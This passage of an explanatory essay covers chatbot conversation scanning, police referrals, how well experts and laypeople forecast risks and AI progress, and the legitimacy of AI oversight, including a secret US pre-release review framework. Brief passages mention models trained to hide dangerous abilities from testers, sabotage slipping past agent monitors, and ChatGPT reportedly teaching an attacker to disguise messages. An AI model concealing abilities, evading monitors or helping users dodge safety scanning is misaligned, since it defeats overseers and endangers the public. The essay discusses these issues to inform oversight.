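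The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI uses software to remove personal information first. But *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the software can miss things and that contractors can sometimes see a summary of what the chatbot remembers about the user. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI told users about the practice, the company did not answer, and pointed to a help page only after publication. Anthropic also has people read conversations to improve its models, but says it does so only for users who have switched on a setting that allows it.

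A safety reviewer reads conversations that software has flagged, and the company must be able to identify the user in order to ban or report them. Hiding usernames would therefore defeat the purpose of the review. It does protect people when contractors grade replies, because the contractors don't need to know who wrote anything.

For users, though, both mean that a stranger reads a private conversation. A user who accepts the search for planned shootings may still object to a contractor reading about their divorce. If the company has explained only the safety review, users who learn of the other kind have a reason to doubt the explanation they had accepted.

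The purposes could also overlap in practice. Suppose a contractor grading replies finds a threat to a school. If the company traces the user and calls the police, product review has become a second way for chats to reach the police, and users may never have heard of it. If the company does nothing and an attack follows, it will have another case like Tumbler Ridge, and the warning will have been read by someone who wasn't looking for threats. A company can reduce the problem by deciding in advance what contractors should do when they find a threat, and by telling users.

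Lost trust could make the scanner less useful. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* notes that people often speak more openly to a computer because they believe no human is there to judge them. Nobody appears to have measured whether the September reports made ChatGPT's users more guarded. If the reports did, a few of the users who now say less may be planning violence, and the scanner will be less likely to find them. Far more probably have no violent plans and had been using the chatbot to talk about things they could not tell anyone else.

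## Is either side better calibrated? The record of tested judgments

Researchers have checked experts' and laypeople's numerical judgments about deaths from various causes and the progress of technology against what happened. Experts were slightly more accurate than laypeople about deaths. In a large forecasting tournament that covered AI, climate technology and weapons, experts were far more accurate than the public but no more accurate than skilled forecasters from outside the field. These results are some reason to trust experts' estimates over the public's, but they are little help in judging who is right about oversight tools, because predicting how fast AI will improve takes different knowledge from predicting how often a company will report the wrong person to the police.

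### How to score a judgment

A person can put risks in the right order and still get the numbers badly wrong. Suppose ten users appeal their bans from a chatbot company, and two win. Beforehand, a lawyer gave every appeal a 20% chance. An engineer gave 90% to the two that won and 60% to the eight that lost. The lawyer was perfectly calibrated, since a fifth of the appeals succeeded, but could not tell a strong appeal from a weak one. The engineer ranked the appeals perfectly but was badly calibrated, because none of the eight appeals given a 60% chance succeeded.

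The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, rewards both skills. It is the average squared difference between the forecasts' stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1.

| | Two appeals that won | Eight appeals that lost | Brier score |
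|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 2 × (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28 | 8 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.32 | 1.60 ÷ 10 = 0.16 |
| Engineer | 2 × (0.9 − 1)² = 0.02 | 8 × (0.6 − 0)² = 2.88 | 2.90 ÷ 10 = 0.29 |

Someone who answered "50%" every time would have scored 0.25 and beaten the engineer. The engineer would have scored 0.01 by keeping the same ranking but giving the weak appeals 10% instead of 60%. Green and Chen used the same measure for predictions about defendants, but subtracted it from 1 so that higher scores were better.

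Luck matters a lot when there are few questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that in a 50-question tournament, a forecaster whose probabilities contained substantial random error would still have a 24% chance of beating one who knew the true odds.

### Estimates of deaths

In 1985 Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported that 15 experts had come closer than laypeople to the true annual death tolls of a range of hazards. When Wright and colleagues ran their own test in 2002, they knew of no other study that had checked expert and lay judgments of the size of risks against the facts. They also saw a problem with the 1985 study, because its participants had scored "risk", which for laypeople can include dread as well as deaths.

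Wright and colleagues therefore asked directly about frequencies. Their experts were underwriters, who assess such risks for a living, and their laypeople were university students. Participants judged how likely people are to die from various conditions, and how likely they are to die once they have one. They also judged how many times more likely one condition was to kill than another.

The underwriters did slightly better than the students on several measures, but both groups made the same mistakes. They overestimated the chance of dying from a condition, whether or not the person already had it. They also underestimated the ratios between conditions. For example, someone might think one disease kills ten times as many people as another when it actually kills a hundred times as many. Both groups still ranked the conditions in roughly the right order. The underwriters' small advantage fits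 Rowe and Wright's review from a year earlier, which found little evidence that experts judge risk more accurately than laypeople. The general public might have done worse than the students, who are not typical laypeople.

Ranking risks in the right order is not enough to set a referral threshold, which also depends on how many harmless users are reported for each dangerous one.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

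From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were either experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. They answered up to 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another, with incentives for accurate forecasts and good arguments. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 questions were known, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

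The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that superforecasters and experts working within their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile of participants. Some of that gap could reflect effort, because the participants had months to research and debate the questions.

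Individually, neither experts nor superforecasters beat a rule that predicted no change. A rule that extended the current trend was also competitive. Many questions asked about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly, so forecasters who expected a notable event or change usually lost points. The median of all the participants' forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. A company or minister who wants to know how a tool will perform would therefore do better to ask a panel than to rely on one respected expert.

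Predicting no change worked badly for AI. Three of the questions were about tests of language models: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result that occurred | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
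|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Treated as four yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' answers have a Brier score of about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82. Both are much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" each time. That comparison is harsh because all four events happened, so a forecaster who expected every possible breakthrough would have scored very well. The four results also share a cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four.

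The experts may have done better here because they understood language models, or because they expected more of any technology they studied. Results on climate technology give some support to the second explanation. Experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts predicted more progress than superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, but they were more accurate only on AI.

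The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views of distant dangers to trust, but it found no clear relationship between accuracy and those views. Participants who did well on the 38 questions were no more or less worried about human extinction than those who did badly. Earlier that year, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments suit questions about distant dangers poorly, because forecasters learn slowly whether they were right and short-run events are poor stand-ins for long-run ones.

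### When AI will do a day's work

A newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has regularly surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025, which lets us compare the three groups' forecasts of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists.

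The public usually expects slower progress than experts do. In 2025, for example, the median expert predicted that by 2030 AI would score 75% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, while the median member of the public predicted 50%. Murphy and colleagues checked whether careless answers could explain such gaps by comparing laypeople who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly. Neither group consistently expected more progress.

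Forecasts did not differ systematically among industry experts, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. Pew, however, found that company and university experts disagreed sharply about whether to trust AI companies. An expert's employer may therefore affect their trust in those companies more than their predictions about the technology.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the survey's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. That wave included questions about METR's time horizon, a measure of how hard a task an AI model can complete. An 80% time horizon of two hours means the model should succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a human expert two hours, however long the model itself takes.

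| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year an AI model first reaches an 80% horizon of eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two medians.

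Going from there to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings. Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Those figures are for 50% success, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a very similar trend for 80%. At either pace, a model would reach eight hours between autumn 2026 and spring 2027, well before any group's median and about ten years before the public's.

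Past doublings may not be a good guide to later ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Models had passed through that easier range before 2026, which would have made earlier progress look faster than it was.

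The horizons are also uncertain. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions. But a consistent error in estimating how long the tasks take people could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The May figure could then be anywhere from 1 hour 21 minutes to 7 hours 8 minutes.

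Later figures differ even more. A reconstruction from other benchmark scores puts the leading 80% horizon on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours, which would mean AI passed the eight-hour mark years before even the superforecasters expected. METR did not measure that figure, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that it badly overstates what AI can do in practice. Using company data on real research tasks, Naam estimates horizons of roughly 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, which are about 133 and 177 times shorter.

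METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, but real work is messier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that AI's abilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's account of their work describes quick gains on tasks a computer can check and weaker results on those that need judgment. Models also designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from a research organisation's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

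The LEAP question was about METR's benchmark, and the public's answer of 2037 looks far too late for that. But a layperson who reads "eight-hour software tasks" may imagine an AI that can take over a day's work in an office, and 2037 would be a more reasonable answer to that question. As with the word "risky", some of the apparent disagreement could come from people answering different questions.

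LEAP also offers evidence on why specialists are more hopeful about AI than the public. In its eighth wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public and 69.8% of superforecasters. Most superforecasters presumably have no career in AI to protect, so self-interest probably doesn't fully explain the experts' optimism.

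### Forecasts of a company's own risk ratings

One set of scored forecasts is closer to the subject of oversight. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the year's developments in AI, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the 421 responses. Nearly three-quarters of the forecasters had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. The forecasters were also unusually worried about AI. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

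The forecasters predicted the results of several technical benchmarks well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were less accurate on a test of hacking skill, where they expected 62% but the best model scored 82%.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise the danger ratings it gives its own models, which are based partly on pre-release testing. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians have a Brier score of about 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

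The forecasters' reasons are more useful than the score because they reveal mistakes about both the technology and how companies would respond to worrying test results. Some thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores or raising their own danger ratings, because doing so would attract scrutiny. Epoch thinks they overestimated this reluctance, though the bigger mistake on weapons was underestimating how much AI could help people without specialist training.

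They also overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. They expected 2%, and the figure was about 0.6%.

Even the best of these forecasters can underestimate how fast AI will improve. Ajeya Cotra, who came third and now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five in January, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

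### Whether the skill carries over to oversight tools

Superforecasters give the best reason to think that good judgment carries over from one subject to another. Most of them earned the title by forecasting world politics, yet they matched experts on questions about weapons, energy and AI. If a company published its scanner's past error rates, superforecasters would probably predict next year's rates better than most laypeople or a privacy lawyer who had never made a numerical forecast.

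Simple rules worked so well in the tournament because a forecaster could look up the current price of hydrogen or the latest test score and adjust it. An outsider who wants to predict how many harmless ChatGPT users will be reported to the police must first guess how many are reported now. For this question, access to the company's and the police's records probably matters more than whether the forecaster is an expert.

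Abuse is harder to forecast than error because it depends on what people in power decide to do. A machine-learning researcher may accurately predict how often a classifier will mistake fiction for a threat, yet have no special insight into whether a future government will use it against protesters. Historians, civil liberties lawyers and people who have lived under heavy surveillance may know more about that. But their forecasts would be hard to score, because a tool's uses can take many years to expand beyond its original purpose, and the people responsible may hide the change.

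Forecasters might repeat their past mistakes when judging oversight tools, even if their skill doesn't carry over. They have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI models would improve, and stronger models are harder to monitor, so forecasters who expect slow progress will tend to overestimate how long monitors will keep working. If specialists are as hopeful about oversight tools as they were about hydrogen, replacements for those monitors will also arrive later than they expect. Both errors would lead experts to underestimate the risk that the tools fail. But this is a guess based on a handful of forecasts on other subjects.

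Although laypeople forecast slow progress, those in the German survey thought a loss of control over AI more likely than the researchers did. People evidently don't infer the danger from how capable they expect AI to become. A layperson who expects modest AI and careless companies could want stronger monitors than an expert who expects powerful AI and competent companies.

### A study that could settle it

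A decisive study would ask experts and laypeople to forecast the same measurable facts about real tools, then compare their forecasts with the results. It would ask separately about harm the tool causes and about the tool failing, so that the novelist and the parent could not give the same answer for opposite reasons.

| Tool | Harm from the tool | Failure of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot scanner | Of the users a company refers to the police next year, what share will the police decide posed no threat? | Of 500 realistic threats that testers plant, what share will the scanner or its reviewers miss? |
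| Monitor for AI agents | In 1,000 harmless tasks, how many will the monitor stop by mistake? | Of 500 attempts at sabotage in a test, what share will it miss? |
| Human approval of loans | What share of the AI system's correct decisions will reviewers overturn? | What share of its wrong decisions will they approve? |

The public sample should be random, with enough people who use chatbots every day and enough who never do. The researchers should report results separately for AI researchers, security engineers, privacy lawyers and police threat assessors. They should compare the groups with and without adjusting for age, gender and education. Including superforecasters would show how much general forecasting skill can achieve without specialist knowledge.

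Company staff should forecast how well their employer's scanner and a competitor's will perform. If they are accurate about the competitor's but consistently too favourable about their own, that would support Sjöberg's claim that experts play down the risks they manage. If they are more accurate about their own, inside knowledge probably improves forecasts more than independence does.

An independent auditor would have to collect the results. Tests with planted threats should stop before a report reaches the police, so that officers don't search for an invented gunman. The police would need to record what they found after each real referral. The researchers should define a false alarm in advance, and a panel that doesn't know the forecasts or whether a user was charged should apply that definition.

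The researchers should also give half of each group, chosen at random, the previous year's error rates before they answer. If laypeople who see the figures forecast as well as experts do, the gap came mostly from missing information, and publishing the figures would close much of it. If the gap remains, experts may better understand how the tools change, or laypeople may doubt the company's numbers. A follow-up question about trust could help distinguish these explanations.

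The Brier score suits yes-or-no questions about common events, but it barely penalizes large errors about rare ones. Suppose one in 1,000 referrals leads to a wrongful arrest. A forecaster who gives each referral the correct 0.1% chance scores 0.0010, and one who gives 2%, twenty times too high, scores 0.0014. For rare harms, the study should have forecasters estimate a rate and score each estimate by how many times too high or too low it was. It should also cover many tools, companies and years, because results from 38 questions depend too much on luck, and it should compare every group with the prediction that last year's rates will continue.

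Finally, participants should state what error rate they would accept, since good forecasts alone can't settle what to do. Suppose experts expect a scanner to refer two harmless people to the police for every planner, and would accept up to five. Laypeople expect 20 and would accept up to 15. So the experts support the scanner and the laypeople oppose it. If the auditor finds that the number is actually ten, the experts should now oppose the scanner and the laypeople should support it.

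## What the disagreement means for the legitimacy of AI oversight

People would still disagree about chatbot scanning even if forecasts were perfect, because they disagree partly about how many harmless people the police may question to prevent one attack. Experts have no special authority on that question, so expertise alone cannot give a company or government the right to decide it. That right also depends on public consent and on fair treatment of the people affected, and chatbot scanning currently has little of either.

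### Facts and values in one decision

In the earlier invented example, a company that lowered its referral threshold reported about 15 more harmless people for each additional person planning violence. Suppose one in 50 of those additional planners would have carried out an attack, and the police prevent it because of the report. The company then reports about 750 more harmless people (15 × 50) for each attack prevented.

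Both of those numbers are matters of fact. The company could measure the first if the police recorded what they found. A specialist in threat assessment could estimate the second, though probably only roughly. If the true share were between one in 500 and one in 10, the total would be between 150 and 7,500.

Whether 750 mistaken referrals for each attack prevented is too many is a question of value. Suppose the parent who fears a school shooting would accept up to 1,000, and the novelist would accept up to 100. The parent then supports the lower threshold and the novelist opposes it, though neither has made a factual mistake. Better evidence would end their dispute only if it showed that the number was at most 100, in which case both would support the lower threshold, or more than 1,000, in which case both would oppose it.

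In real disputes, facts and value judgments are rarely so easy to separate. Somebody has to decide whether a user who described violent fantasies but had no plan counts as a false alarm, and that choice affects the "factual" error rate. The ratio also doesn't show who the 750 people are, and the parent might withdraw support if most of them were teenagers or people with a mental illness. When the evidence allows anything from 150 to 7,500, an adviser who recommends assuming the worst is judging which mistake is worse.

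The public has no single set of values for a company to adopt. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, asked 1,649 Americans how a chatbot should handle situations in which two values conflict. In one, a user who has had a bad day and has little savings wants a resignation letter, and the chatbot can either write it at once or first go through the risks. Safety was the top value for 33% of participants, honesty for 23%, autonomy for 19%, helpfulness for 18% and equity for 8%. The study was not about who should monitor chatbot users, but people whose values differ this much are also unlikely to agree about referring users to the police.

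### Whether public fear should count

In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued for keeping public fear out of risk regulation. He wrote that "democratic governments should respond to people's values, not to their blunders". By blunders he meant factual mistakes that come from mental shortcuts such as the availability heuristic. According to *Fear of Democracy*, a critical review by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), his remedy was to delegate authority to experts protected from political pressure.

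Those experts would rely on cost-benefit analysis, which takes probabilities from scientists and values from people's own choices. Suppose workers accept a job with an extra one in 100,000 chance of death each year if it pays $100 more. For 100,000 such workers, the extra pay would total $10 million and there would be one additional expected death, so an analyst would value preventing a death at $10 million. Sunstein therefore counts the public's values, but he infers them from what people pay or accept, not from what they demand after a disaster.

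His argument is strong in the case of Tumbler Ridge. Ministers and the public could see the eight deaths, but not how many users would be mistakenly reported to the police under a lower threshold. An expert body setting the threshold a year later, with both figures, might well choose better than a minister in the week after the shooting.

However, the method needs prices for the harms of scanning, and no market sets one for having a stranger read one's messages or for a mistaken visit from the police. Analysts can survey people on what they would pay to avoid these harms, but some refuse to answer and others give an absurd figure. Analysts usually discard such responses, although people who refuse to put a price on privacy may be expressing a value they hold.

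In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) replied to Sunstein that "a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing such perceptions" as products of limited reasoning. They base this on cultural cognition, the theory that people's values shape which dangers they see. Someone who calls a scanner dangerous may be objecting to a society in which companies inform on their customers. An official who treats this only as a mistake about error rates does not address that objection. Kahan and Slovic add that worldviews influence experts' risk assessments too, so giving experts the decision does not remove values from it.

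But a belief can express a value and still be false. If someone who distrusts the police thinks a scanner wrongly reports 10,000 people a year, and the true number is 100, a democracy should take the distrust seriously and correct the number. Kahan and colleagues accept that good regulation depends on highly technical information. They also offer what may be the best defence of Sunstein's plan: dry expert analysis can keep the law from taking sides between rival visions of a good society. But they would prefer a procedure that is "both rational and respectful of diverse cultural worldviews", and they admit that devising one is difficult.

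One compromise is for governments to respond to what people would want if they knew the facts. The forecasting study proposed earlier could help estimate this, because some participants would see a scanner's error rates before stating what rate they would accept. If most of those participants still opposed the scanner, officials could no longer attribute the opposition to ignorance.

### What the sheep farmers knew

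The public can contribute facts as well as values, though the argument so far has assumed that only experts know the facts. The British sociologist Brian Wynne described a case in which laypeople knew facts that the experts lacked. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. The government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep, and its scientists expected the contamination to fall within weeks because they were relying on what they knew of clay soils, which trap caesium. The acidic, peaty soils of the hills let it pass back into the grass and then into the sheep, and restrictions on some farms lasted until 2012.

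The farmers were not experts on radioactivity, but they knew the land and the animals. When scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether a clay mineral spread on the ground would reduce contamination, farmers pointed out that hill sheep do badly in enclosures. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason. The farmers were also distrustful because they remembered official secrecy about a 1957 fire at the nearby Sellafield nuclear site. Wynne argued that they were judging how the institutions behaved, and that better physics lessons would not have changed this.

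Hill farmers are specialists in hill farming, so their case does not show that laypeople in general know better than experts. A member of the public who has never used a chatbot may have no comparable knowledge of scanning, but some groups probably do. Teenagers know which threats are jokes or song lyrics, novelists know how people research a violent scene, and people who have had a mental health crisis may know what happens when the police arrive. A company could ask such people to read invented examples of flagged conversations before it writes its rules. If they interpreted the examples more accurately than its reviewers did, they would improve the company's factual knowledge as well as tell it what they value.

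### Results, public input and fair procedure

Political scientists commonly distinguish three grounds on which an authority can claim legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf separated legitimacy based on results, where the authority solves people's problems, from legitimacy based on public input, where its decisions reflect what people want. Vivien Schmidt added a third ground, the quality of the procedure that turns input into results, including whether it is open, accountable and fair.

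| Ground | What would justify a chatbot scanner | Where scanning stands |
|---|---|---|
| Results | It prevents serious harm at an acceptable cost in privacy and false accusations. | Unknown. Outsiders lack the figures on missed attackers and mistaken referrals. |
| Public input | The people affected, or their representatives, choose or approve the rules. | Weak. Companies write their own thresholds. |
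| Fair procedure | People know the rules, impartial reviewers apply them, and someone can correct mistakes. | Partial. Users can appeal against a ban, but a successful appeal cannot undo a police visit. |

Accepting a company's terms of service is weak evidence of consent, because few customers could say what the terms allow. Even a customer who has read every word can consent only for themselves. The pupils at a school that a user threatens never agreed to the company's threshold, although they could die if it is too high. Public input therefore has to include people who do not use the product, which usually means involving a legislature or regulator.

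Polls are a poor substitute for that involvement. A minister could cite the 77% of Canadians who favoured a duty to report as evidence that the public wants some rule, but the poll gives little guidance on where to set the threshold.

Fair procedure affects whether people see an authority as legitimate, as well as whether it is legitimate. In the 1980s, the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts. He found that their willingness to accept an authority depended heavily on whether they thought it had treated them fairly, not just on whether they had won. A company could exploit this by giving users a polite hearing under a bad rule, so evidence that people feel well treated cannot show that a tool deserves their acceptance.

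### What people chose in seven countries

Most polls ask about one feature of regulation at a time, so people can say they want every feature. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between packages whose features vary at random. If people chose between flats that differed in rent, size and location, for example, researchers could work out from the choices how much location mattered to them, without asking directly.

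The experiment ran in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with 14,239 participants from online panels. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal combined three features:

- its purpose, either to protect people from harm by AI or to strengthen innovation
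- who would develop it, either government authorities or technology firms
- whether it would apply nationally or internationally

Because the features varied independently, Lundgren and Tallberg could compare how often people chose safety proposals and innovation proposals while the other two features balanced out. If purpose made no difference, each kind would win half the time. Safety proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. Government beat technology firms by only about 3 points, and international rules beat national ones by a similar margin.

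The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, but in China it was too small to rule out chance. The preference for government was less widespread. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government, but Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. People favoured government more clearly in policing and warfare than in the workplace.

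Two details suggest that many of these preferences were not firmly held. Participants picked the first proposal 56% of the time, so a proposal's position on the screen influenced them about as much as safety did. (This does not distort the results, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions.) The preference for government was also 3 or 4 points stronger on the second and third topics each participant saw than on the first, where it must have been close to zero. But the results were slightly stronger among the 61% of participants who passed a demanding attention check, so careless answers do not explain them.

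On chatbot scanning, the experiment modestly supports those who, like David Eby in British Columbia, do not want companies to set their own thresholds. It does not clearly support scanning itself, because a participant who chose to protect people from "AI harms" might have wanted companies to catch users planning violence, or wanted protection from an AI system that reads private messages.

Participants with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job gave less priority to safety and more to government than other participants did. They were not AI experts, but people like them write most regulations. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules that don't match public preferences are likely to lose trust and compliance. That is plausible, but their experiment asked people to choose between hypothetical proposals and did not test how they react to rules they dislike.

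Trust may also affect how much oversight people will support. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of Americans and found that those who trusted the government more were more likely to favour regulating AI, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear link with either kind of trust. They asked only whether AI requires regulation, while Bullock and colleagues asked about specific measures, such as slowing AI development or banning some systems. People may need to trust a government more before they will give it such powers.

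### A secret framework for testing AI models

The United States has adopted a system for reviewing AI models before release, but the public cannot read its rules. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would review the most advanced models before companies release them. The administration completed the framework around the start of August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) describes the request and lawsuit on the organisation's behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

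Later that month the government handed over 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. It then refused to release the key documents, despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came in a letter dated 30 October, which became public in early November.

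Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of the 30 records, totaling 60 pages, that it withheld. They were the seven-page framework itself, a draft executive order that the government identified as the record covering its legal authority, and 28 messages to AI companies about which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release.

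The government mainly argued that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It also said the names of the partners came from confidential customer lists, and that some of the material was legal advice or internal deliberation.

Secrecy would matter less if companies could ignore the framework, but several commentators doubt that they can. In June the government had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the forced withdrawal arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the new framework voluntary "in name only". The legal scholar J. Benton Heath, writing for Just Security, noted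 that the executive order itself creates no compulsory licence. He argued that the administration would need authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress to impose one lawfully.

The framework may work well, but outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews catch dangerous models or delay safe ones. An elected president ordered it, which gives it some claim to public input, but voters cannot judge rules they have not seen. The procedure also seems to treat companies unfairly. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, and that the administration largely left developers of open-source models out of its preview. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that basic questions remain open, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share a model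 with other governments.

Some of this secrecy is easier to defend than the rest. If the framework lists the exact abilities that testers look for, a developer could train a model to hide them, and a hostile government could learn which abilities worry US officials. But it would not help anyone evade a review to know which law authorises it, how long it can take, how a company can challenge the result, or how many models the government has held back. The government says it could not separate out any part that was fit to release. A judge can test such a claim by examining the withheld records in private, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on this one.

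### Publishing thresholds and error rates

Publication would give the public some of the facts that experts inside a company already have. Under Geist's proposal, chatbot companies would publish their referral standards and yearly totals. To show results, a company would also need to publish how many referrals the police found to be mistaken and how many planted threats its scanner missed.

One objection to disclosure is that it helps evaders. Someone who knows that a company calls the police when a message includes a target, a weapon and a date can leave out the date. Public thresholds for reviewing AI models have a similar weakness. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* explains that the computing power used in training is easy to measure, but developers can stay just under a limit based on it or make a model more capable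 after training without crossing the limit. It recommends using any threshold, published or secret, only as a first screen, backed by tests of dangerous abilities and the power to update the criteria.

For scanning, the risk depends on how much detail a company reveals. A general standard such as "credible and imminent", which OpenAI has already published, is of little use to an attacker. The phrases and patterns that trigger a flag are much more useful, and error rates fall somewhere in between. Publishing a miss rate of 40% might encourage someone to take the chance, but schools and police would also know not to rely on the scanner. Secrecy is an imperfect defence anyway, since the Tumbler Ridge attacker reportedly learned from ChatGPT itself how to disguise her messages.

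Disclosure may also alarm people, as when an engineer's list of unlikely leaks makes nuclear waste seem more dangerous. Breast screening offers some evidence of this. It finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, so some healthy women receive treatment they do not need. In a randomised trial published in *The Lancet* in 2015, Jolyn Hersch and colleagues gave 879 Australian women a leaflet about screening, and half of the leaflets explained this problem. Women who read the explanation understood screening better, but fewer intended to be screened (74%, compared with 87% of the others).

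If scanning is similar, publishing error rates will reduce support for it. Companies may dislike that, but it is a weak reason to keep the rates from the public, because support that depends on people not knowing the error rate is weak evidence of their values. Companies can still avoid needless alarm by giving the numbers in context. For example, if a company referred 145 of its 100 million users to the police, and the police found no threat in 100 of those cases, readers would need both facts.

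Publication alone is unlikely to make users comfortable. In Tran and colleagues' experiment, telling people that their chats were being collected or asking for their consent lowered their concern by only two or three points out of 100.

### Independent tests

People who distrust a company will also distrust its statistics, so somebody else has to check them. Outside tests have exposed errors in similar tools. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 facial recognition algorithms, most of them from companies. Many were 10 to 100 times more likely, depending on the algorithm, to confuse two Black or Asian people than two white people. An average error rate from the manufacturer would have hidden this difference, which could change a person's view of whether a scanner is fair.

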